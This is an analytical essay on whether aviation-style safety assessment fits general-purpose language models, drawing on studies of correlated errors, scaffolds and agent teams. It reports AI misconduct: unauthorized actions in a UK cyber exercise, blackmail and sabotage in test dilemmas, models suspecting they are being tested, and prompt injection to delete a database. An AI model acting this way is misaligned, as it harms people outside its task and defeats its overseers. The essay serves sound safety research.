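The engineer first lists the model's functions. The engineer can list tasks people need the model for, such as translating contracts, writing code and answering medical questions. "Continue a text" is a more obvious entry, but it describes how the model works, as "pump hydraulic fluid" would for a brake. An airplane has a limited number of functions (the S18 has nine basic ones), whereas the list of tasks for a general-purpose model has no natural end. Any task missing from the list will have no failure conditions and no assurance level.

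For the tasks on the list, the engineer can go through the four kinds of misbehavior and write "gives a false answer". In aviation, that would be an incomplete failure condition because the description must include the circumstances. If the model gives the wrong flash point for a solvent, a student may lose a mark or a chemist may start a fire. The severity could range from no safety effect to catastrophic, and nothing in the model's design narrows that range.

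The engineer can't draw up functional failure sets either, because the other members of each set would be parts of products that don't exist yet. The engineer therefore has no basis for assigning a level. A cautious engineer might choose level A anyway, but level A work consists largely of checking an item against requirements that come from a system, and this model isn't part of one. The developer still wouldn't know what to do next.

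### One model in three products

Now suppose three organizations start using the model:

- An office software company uses it to draft replies to email. The tool sees only the message that the user is answering, and the user reads each draft before sending it.
- A hospital software company uses it for triage in emergency departments. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms, and the model recommends how soon a doctor should see the patient.
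- A regional ambulance service uses it as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. The agent maintains the servers that dispatchers rely on, and it can run any command an administrator can.

Each organization can do a hazard assessment. The table applies aviation's severity classes to the people each product affects. The conditions and classes are illustrative.

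| Product | Failure condition | Likely effect | Class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | No draft appears | The user writes the reply | No safety effect | E |
| Email | The draft gives the wrong time for an appointment, and the user sends it | Confusion and a little extra work | Minor | D |
| Triage | No recommendation appears | The nurse decides without it, slightly more slowly | Minor | D |
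| Triage | The model rates a heart attack as not urgent, and the nurse accepts this | The patient may die while waiting | Hazardous | B |
| Servers | The agent stops working | Staff do the maintenance | Minor | D |
| Servers | The agent deletes the dispatch database and its backups | Ambulances arrive late for hours, and several people may die | Catastrophic | A |

Each function takes the level of its worst failure condition, so email is at level D, triage at B and server maintenance at A. If nothing else in each product could prevent the harm, the model takes the function's level, and the same weights have a different level in each product. As with the S18's brakes, the highest levels come from the function going wrong or operating without being asked to, rather than from losing the function.

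Small changes to a product can change its level. If the email tool could read the user's whole mailbox, it might put a colleague's medical diagnosis into a reply to a client. That could cause real distress, which points to a major classification and level C. If the server agent worked for a cinema's booking site, its worst failure might be minor. Even "an agent with control of servers" is therefore too vague a description to determine a level.

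The result also depends on the severity scale. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives four severity categories for general-purpose models, based partly on a US military standard. Its top category includes a single death, whereas aviation normally requires two or more deaths for a catastrophic rating. On this scale, triage would also be catastrophic. The scale includes harms that airplanes do not cause, such as radicalization or a serious error that affects many individuals. Each industry would have to agree on a scale for its levels to be meaningful, as the FAA did for small airplanes.

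Neither scale deals well with a single error repeated at many sites. Suppose 500 hospitals each use the triage product for 200 patients a day, or 100,000 a day in total. One patient in 10,000 has an unusual kind of heart attack that the model always misjudges, and nurses catch nine of every ten such mistakes. One patient a day will go untreated for too long, or 365 a year, while the average hospital sees fewer than one case a year. Aviation judges severity for a single airplane and relies on frequency limits to account for the size of the fleet, but those limits don't cover development errors. A regulator could add up the cases for one triage product, but if other products built on the model had the same weakness, it is unclear who would add up theirs.

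The developer might try to assess the model in advance for every use it can imagine, as car suppliers do with a safety element out of context. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), three safety researchers at the University of York describe how hard this was for an electric car motor that one of them advised on. A car might have, for example, one motor on the rear axle or one at each wheel, and analyzing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analyzing an actual design. A general-purpose model would probably be harder still to assess this way, because the motor had only a handful of arrangements and turned wheels in all of them.

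### Adding a guard

The aviation rules let engineers assign a lower assurance level to one component if another, independent one would also have to go wrong for the hazard to occur. The ambulance service could place an ordinary program between the agent and the servers to block any command that deletes a backup. The catastrophe would then happen only if the agent issued such a command and the program let it through. If the program were at level A, the model could be at level C.

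The hospital company could do something similar with a program that raises an alarm when a patient's pulse, blood pressure or oxygen reading is dangerous. If that program were at level B, the model could be at level D, but only for patients whose readings are abnormal. Some people have heart attacks with normal readings, and for them the model is the only member of the functional failure set, so its level stays at B.

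The nurse does not count as a member of the set. A company that expects nurses to catch bad advice could argue for a lower severity class, but it would need better evidence about nurses than Boeing had about pilots.

These programs work because engineers can write down exactly what they must block. Nobody can list every harmful command or every piece of bad medical advice, so a company may want to use a second language model as the checker. Whether this lowers the first model's level depends on whether the two are independent. The checker has a different task, so the company could perhaps claim functional independence. Item independence is harder to claim. A second copy of the same model clearly doesn't provide it. Two models from different companies might, but their developers may have trained them on much of the same text, so both could contain a misconception that is common in it.

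### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured this in several ways, and most of them found that models share far more errors than independent ones would.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes existing results from 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Using the two best models available may therefore provide less independence than using two mediocre ones.

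A vote among models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote did not always select it.

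Forecasts are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors with correlation *r*, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

Averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 removes only 15 percent of the variance. With a correlation of 0.2, a typical value for people, it removes 53 percent.

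#### Programs written by models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the original entry test, and the researchers ran each of these on a million further inputs. More than half of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

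Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so it has to find the smallest circle that contains them. The faulty programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much too large if the points lie nearly in a straight line. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in three programming languages.

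Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually bad program, but poorly when several programmers had misunderstood the same thing.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. They calculated how much of the benefit of independent failures is achieved when programs vote on the answer. A vote among three programs achieved 43 percent of that benefit, or 27 percent if one model wrote all three. Five programs did hardly better than three. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so a company could not create independence by giving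 two copies of a model different instructions. The failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a safety engineer would most want an independent check.

#### Models that check other models

The studies closest to the guard in the example examine models as reviewers. Self-checking appears to be weak. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a finding that 14 models missed an average of 64.5 percent of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Suppose the ambulance agent issues a destructive command in one of every 10,000 tasks, and its checker misses one such command in 100. If the agent's and checker's failures were independent, a destructive command would get through once in a million tasks. If the checker instead missed 64.5 percent of these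 commands, one would get through about once in 15,500 tasks.

A different model seems to review work better than the model that wrote it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. However, two reviews by the best of the other models did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from independence.

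The best evidence that different models make errors independently comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), in which recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged whether agents' work met a list of criteria. The models' errors overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two independent judges who were each wrong with probability *p* would have an overlap of p / (2 − p). Their overlap would be 16.1 percent if each were wrong about 28 percent of the time. Judges with that error rate would be of little use as safety guards, and if the judges in the paper were more accurate, their errors were still correlated.

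Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Kim and colleagues. They may both be right, because Nogueira and colleagues measured which programs fail the same tests, while Kim and colleagues measured which models choose the same wrong answer. At present, nobody can tell from a model's accuracy or maker how independent its errors will be from another model's.

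These results would make it difficult to show that any two language models are independent, so the hospital or ambulance service would probably have to develop both to the full level. A second model may still be worth having because it catches some errors, but it should not be the reason for accepting a less reliable first one. McDermid and colleagues similarly believe that using one AI system to assure the safety of another is prone to common-mode failures, in which both systems go wrong in the same way, unless the second model had different training data.

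### The case for assessing only products

Many safety engineers conclude from problems like these that a model by itself has no safety level. Khlaaf argued this in 2023, while working for the security company Trail of Bits. She wrote that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. For general-purpose models, this makes evaluating risk "intractable" because they have too many applications. She points out that type certification covers a particular design, and that nobody has a procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every domain. Engineers also can't rely on the design documents instead, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

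Her alternative is to define an operational design domain for each intended use and assess the risks of each use separately. The domain includes the field of application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, the assets at stake, and protected characteristics such as race and disability. Assessors search combinations of these for hazards. For example, a program that recognizes skin cancer may have been trained on too few pictures of dark skin. An assessor who considered only the medical use might miss this, but would probably notice it if required to consider race in combination with that use.

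Other frameworks contain the same condition. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, requires developers to support a main claim that applies to a system only "while operating within its defined scope". McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, which in a care home must limit its force when it touches frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance workers, who need to be able to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

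In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar position by considering misuse. They point out that phishing emails are just regular emails. One might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They conclude that people have to specify a context before they can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe.

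Narayanan and Kapoor took this further a year later in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker can divide a plan into harmless steps, such as reading social media profiles and writing a polite message, and give the model one step at a time. Only the attacker's program contains the whole plan. They therefore want the main defenses to be downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers and the screening of orders for biological materials. They also think regulators are right to focus more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it.

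However, Narayanan and Kapoor hold a less strict version of this view. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whoever asks for them, and that developers should train models to refuse such requests. They also want outside experts to probe new models for early warning of dangerous abilities. Those experts would examine a model before knowing which products will use it, which Khlaaf's argument seems mostly to rule out.

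### Hazards that do not depend on the product

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agreed with several of their points but argued against ruling out either approach, because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. Measures presumably belong in the model when they address hazards that look much the same in almost any product.

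Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example. By then it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Suppose a company built the email tool on such a model. Its assessors would list wrong times and missing drafts, and would rate neither as worse than minor. But anyone who could get the tool to carry out other requests could use it to help break into computers. To foresee this, an assessor needs to know what the model can do and whether strangers will be able to send it requests. The second fact is the kind of context Narayanan and Kapoor require, but the developer knows it before having any customers.

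Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. In 2024 they cited an analysis that found this marginal risk was low for open models that look for software flaws. That may have been true of models then, but two years later a model could find such flaws by itself. The marginal risk depends on the model, so someone has to test each new one.

#### Weights that nobody can recall

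Aviation authorities can ground an airplane if they discover that its hazard assessment was wrong, as they did with the 737 MAX. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can similarly withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall those copies if a later product assessment finds a serious hazard. It therefore has to consider all the likely uses before publication, even if its list of them is incomplete.

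*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a June 2026 article in Transformer, argues against a US export control on Mythos partly because such a control works only on something that is in one place, and within days Chinese companies released comparable models that anyone could download. There is less reason to restrict a model once others like it are public, which makes it more important to assess the first model with a dangerous ability, because nobody will get another chance.

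#### Use inside the company

A developer usually uses a new model internally before selling it, for example by having agents write code and run experiments. The agents may have access to valuable computers, the model's weights and the tests used to decide whether the next model is ready for release. This internal use already involves a system with functions, users and an operating environment, so the developer could begin a hazard assessment before it has customers. One failure condition might be that an agent weakens a safety test and nobody notices. Its severity would depend on what the developer later did based on the test result.

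This point fits Khlaaf's argument because it supplies the context she asks for, but it is a problem for rules that begin when a company puts a product on the market. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complained that many proposed policies ignored the practicalities of building powerful AI safely. Legislators have begun to notice internal use. The proposed FRONTIER Act in the US would require reports on the risks of internal use, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

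### When the model does what the user wants

Misuse is the hardest case to fit into the aviation procedure. The hazard assessment covers functions that are lost, go wrong or operate when not requested. A model that writes a flawless phishing email on request fits none of these categories, because it is performing its function correctly for someone who intends harm.

Other branches of safety engineering do consider harm from systems that work. Carmakers assess the "safety of the intended function", which McDermid and colleagues describe as asking whether a system is safe if it operates as intended. Khlaaf also argues that a system can meet its specification and still be dangerous. These approaches would help with a triage model that follows its instructions but overlooks an unusual patient. They help less when a user looks for the most harmful thing a model can do, because that user also chooses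 when and how often it happens. That frequency depends on people's intentions, which engineers can't measure on a test bench.

The procedure can more easily handle an attack on an innocent user's product. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who writes as ekr (2026), warns that models can do serious damage without any attacker, and that an attacker who can supply input can trigger misbehavior on purpose. For example, someone might hide an instruction to delete the dispatch database in a file that the ambulance agent reads. The failure condition and its severity are the same as before. But the argument for lowering the model's level is weaker, because the attacker can write the text so that it also deceives a second model acting as the checker. The wording would not affect a program that blocks the deletion of backups.

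### Which steps carry over?

The aviation procedure works reasonably well for each of the three products. Their makers can list functions, describe failures and judge severity, and the results differ as common sense would suggest. The makers would need a severity scale for their industry and would have to be cautious about claims of independence. For the model alone, the procedure fails at the first step, listing the functions, and each later step depends on the one before. More careful work by the developer would not fix this, because the missing information is about other people's products.

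The developer can still improve those people's assessments. McDermid and colleagues tentatively suggest that developers could describe the general ways a model tends to go wrong. For example, it may perform worse on cases unlike its training data, so the hospital company would ask how its patients differ from the people in those data. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* makes the related point that a metal rod for a car is equally strong whether or not a safety standard for it exists, but that it would be foolish to use the rod without one.

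Dangerous abilities need a different kind of assessment, for which aviation has a partial precedent. Engineers separately analyze some events that can affect many systems at once, which they call "particular risks". The standard example is an engine that bursts and throws out fragments, which can sever electrical, hydraulic and fuel lines at the same time. McDermid and colleagues think that the abilities AI developers test for, such as automating cyberattacks, resemble these risks more than they resemble hazards or failure modes. The comparison seems apt, because an engine can burst whatever the pilots are using it for. But engineers who study a burst engine have a drawing of the airplane and can move a hydraulic line out of the fragments' path. A developer whose model can break into computers has no complete list of the systems it might reach, and can't redesign most of them because they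 belong to other people.

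## Do test results for a model hold in the systems built on it?

A developer can test a general-purpose model before anyone has built a product on it, then pass the results to its customers. Aviation suppliers do something similar when they develop a display to an assumed assurance level and leave the aircraft manufacturer to check the assumptions. This saves work because most of the supplier's evidence stays valid after installation. A display that drew the horizon correctly on the test bench will draw the same horizon from the same inputs in the cockpit.

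A company that builds a model into a product (an integrator) writes instructions for the model, connects it to tools, and may have several copies work together. These choices affect the model's inputs, so the model may face situations that its developer never tested. Several studies from 2026 measured how much a model's abilities and behavior change as a result.

### How surrounding software changes a model's abilities

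To act as an agent, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. Integrators often use a different scaffold from the developer's.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models from three companies with three scaffolds each. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternated between thinking and acting. The other two made it plan first, and one of these also had it review its progress. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect count as wrong answers. It changed GPT-5.5's accuracy by only 6 points.

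At the harder level, the most capable Claude model gained the most from planning, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. One weakness of the study is that the simplest scaffold had slightly different tools. Another is that Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which may have made the planning scaffolds more useful than usual.

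Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliably each one ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, meaning a model with a particular scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves.

Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not solve this problem. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

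M / (M + S/n),

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, S is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal, a benchmark with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has. Three scaffolds would raise the limit to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues calculated that unlimited extra tasks would improve the reliability of the existing benchmarks by at most about 0.1. Developers who want their results to be useful to integrators would often do better to test more scaffolds.

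Other studies found much smaller effects. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models each attempted 642 coding tasks with three scaffolds. The task explained 32 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7 percent and the scaffold 0.3 percent. Across two of the models, only one of six comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with one scaffold than with the other two. Costs varied more, since one model processed twice as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests models on investment banking work, found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

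An integrator could reasonably use published scores to choose a few candidate models. But it would still need to test them in its own scaffold, because it would not know whether its combination would behave like Inkling or like the two stable models.

### Teams of agents

An integrator also needs to know how a model will behave when the safe choice has a downside. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents that all ran the same model. One agent in each team was the project manager and divided the work among eight programmers. The study tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and arrangement.

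In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

These goals conflict. Catching 95 percent of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs an average of

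(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams of agents running Mythos Preview, an early release of Claude Mythos, had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent running the same model, and missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance getting more views against spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

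In these figures, the gap varies too much for developers to publish a simple correction that integrators could apply to single-agent results, even for models from one developer.

The main cause in the sepsis task seems to be that no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Agents in teams tended to complete their assigned parts, but they were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and fix it. Accounting for these three behaviors shrank the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. The same behaviors explained less of the gap in the news task. Aviation addresses a similar problem by keeping integration work at the function's full development assurance level.

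Letting the agents use a group chat or review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write safety requirements for the whole program and appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent's results, although Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the news task.

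The study covers only Claude models and tasks with deliberately incompatible goals. A third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, showed a clear gap for Opus 4.1, some gaps for Opus 4.7 and smaller ones for the other models. So a team does not always behave worse than a single agent, but an integrator cannot tell from single-agent tests whether its own team will.

### Agents that serve different users

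An integrator can design its own team of agents, but it has less control when its product interacts with agents that work for other people, such as when several patients' assistants try to book appointments at the same clinic. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios with up to five models, comparing one agent that served everyone with separate agents for each user.

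In one set of scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 percent if they could message each other and 7 percent if they could not. In larger groups, many agents never acted.

The gap between separate agents and a single agent could depend on small details. At the simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, separate agents running GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.8 percent for a single agent. When the same kind of information arrived over several calls, the separate agents' success rate fell to 56.9 percent, while the single agent's was 92.6 percent. A developer that tested only the first condition would have concluded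 that its model worked well in both arrangements.

Some of the problems came from the software that connected the agents. In group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the purchase had nearly always been sent this request, but had it in its working context only 47 to 67 percent of the time when it paid. The researchers reran failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73 percent of these attempts succeeded, compared with 45.5 percent when rerun without any change. Allowing only a lead agent to pay made almost no difference, even though lead agents had helped with the computing budget.

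These scenarios mostly measure how well agents serve users. Every scenario involved a shortage, so they probably overstate how often separate agents would do worse in ordinary use. But they show that an integrator can improve results without changing the model, and that a fix for one product may not work in another.

### What changed a model's behavior in the UK replays

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had given the model internet access and tested it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases, so an integrator cannot use this rate to estimate how often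 a product with those safeguards would misbehave.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious case in a simulation where the model could not harm anyone. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested its target was a real person outside the exercise.

With about four of the added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and go beyond its task. Yet even with all 16, it continued in every run the researchers observed. Five other models also frequently continued in situations where they had given the right answer. A developer that tests a model by asking what it should do may therefore learn little about what it will do during a long task.

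An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 percent. The researchers put the instruction in the summary, and it might have worked better among the main instructions, where an integrator would normally put it. An integrator that relies on a prohibition would still have to test how often the model follows it.

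The researchers then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious kind of action in 60 percent of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In deciding against it, GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the action would be harmful or outside its task. An integrator that gave GPT-5.5 better tools might remove the obstacles that kept its rate at zero.

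The result for Opus 5.5 may not carry over either. Newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test, and they might act differently in a product that did not resemble one. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from this suspicion. Their evidence also comes only from cybersecurity exercises and depends partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how the models made their decisions.

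### Training that mainly improves the test score

Test results can also mislead if the developer has trained the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of runs.

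The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, which reduced its rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

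A misbehavior rate of 1 percent would be accurate for those dilemmas, but an integrator could easily mistake it for evidence of how the model behaves in general. The integrator therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on similar cases.

Kutasov and colleagues also found two reasons why good behavior in a chatbot may not carry over to other products. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools, which was enough for chatbots but not for agents. Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Integrators often rename the assistants they build, so even this apparently cosmetic change may be worth testing.

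### Alignment training that carried over

The same researchers found that some training did carry over to very different situations. They trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the model had no tools and no goal of its own to pursue. This training reduced misbehavior in the original tests as much as training on test-like dilemmas did, with 1/28 of the data. The resulting model also did better in the broader audits.

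The quality of the advice strongly affected the model's behavior. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved in 19 percent of runs instead of about 1 percent.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning focused on avoiding harm, so the experiment does not show whether the benefits would survive training that rewards a model only for completing tasks.

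These results are good evidence that a model can learn principles that apply beyond its training examples, but they don't establish how far those principles extend. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had used these methods for every production model since Opus 4.5. That presumably includes Mythos 5, which still took unauthorized actions in July.

An integrator also can't predict a model's behavior from a description of only one stage of its training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different intended values, then gave both identical alignment training. The two models then adopted different values.

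A larger set of safety tests is more encouraging for integrators. Starace cites a study by Gringras that ran 62,808 evaluations of six models in four configurations and found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety if the test format stayed the same. This suggests that some safety results hold when the scaffold changes, though products often change the format too.

### What an integrator can reuse

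An integrator can rely more on evidence that a model can do something than on evidence that it cannot. If a model has found serious software flaws with one scaffold, an integrator should assume that it could do so in another product. If it found none, the scaffold may have been too weak. The product's hazard assessment should also include any misbehavior seen in testing, even if the model seemed to have detected that it was in a simulation, and should not leave out a type of misbehavior just because the developer's tests did not find it.

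| Developer's evidence | What an integrator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability | Assume that it still has the ability |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Test again with the product's tools |
| The model misbehaved in some situation | Include that failure in the hazard assessment and measure how often it occurs in the product |
| The model rarely misbehaves | Check whether the developer trained on similar cases, then test again |
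| The model ranks well on a benchmark | Choose candidates, then compare them in the product's scaffold |
| The model gives good answers about safety | Test what it does during realistic tasks |
| A single agent behaves safely | Test again if agents will work in a team or meet other users' agents |

An integrator that retrains the model on its own data has to repeat even more of the work. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the data before training was an effective safeguard for AI models that work with proteins, but that it might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose.

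Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks reliably rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold. Developers could therefore make more of their evidence reusable by testing a model with a specific scaffold, tools and instructions, and supplying them all together. An integrator that installed them all unchanged could reuse the results for similar tasks.

Suppose a hospital software company wants to be 95 percent confident that its triage product misjudges fewer than one in 1,000 urgent patients. It needs to test about 3,000 urgent cases without a mistake. If the developer has already run 2,000 suitable cases in the same configuration without a mistake, the company needs about 1,000 more. If the company adds a second agent or changes the scaffold, it should plan to run all 3,000 itself, because nobody yet knows how far the developer's results would apply to the changed system.

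## What do AI developers and regulators use instead of an assigned level?

Developers of general-purpose models cannot assign a level based on the hazards of products they know nothing about, but they still have to decide how carefully to test and protect each model. The largest AI companies base this decision on what the model can do. The European Union goes by the amount of training computation and a list of sensitive uses, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. Safety engineers and auditors have adapted other methods from older industries.

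### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model that triggers added safeguards, whatever products companies build on it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two kinds of threshold, High and Critical. If a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI can release it only once safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. This requirement therefore covers internal use, which product rules often miss.

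#### From a test result to a safeguard

In 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical rule for the first time, to a model called Astra. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

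On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and it began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, the testers built a new benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this benchmark than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

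Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and it gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system. On September 1, OpenAI rated the model Critical.

This step still required judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and the tests OpenAI described covered only a few. OpenAI had to infer from those tests how Astra would do against other systems, much as aircraft engineers have to judge the effects of a failure they cannot stage.

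Because of the rating, OpenAI had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and in tests designed to trick it, the model refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one request in 12 that it did not refuse. If an attacker made five attempts and each independently had that chance of success, at least one would succeed 36 percent of the time. OpenAI therefore added programs that screen conversations, stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky, and limits on who can use the most advanced abilities. These layers resemble the members of a functional failure set, and here too it matters whether they are independent.

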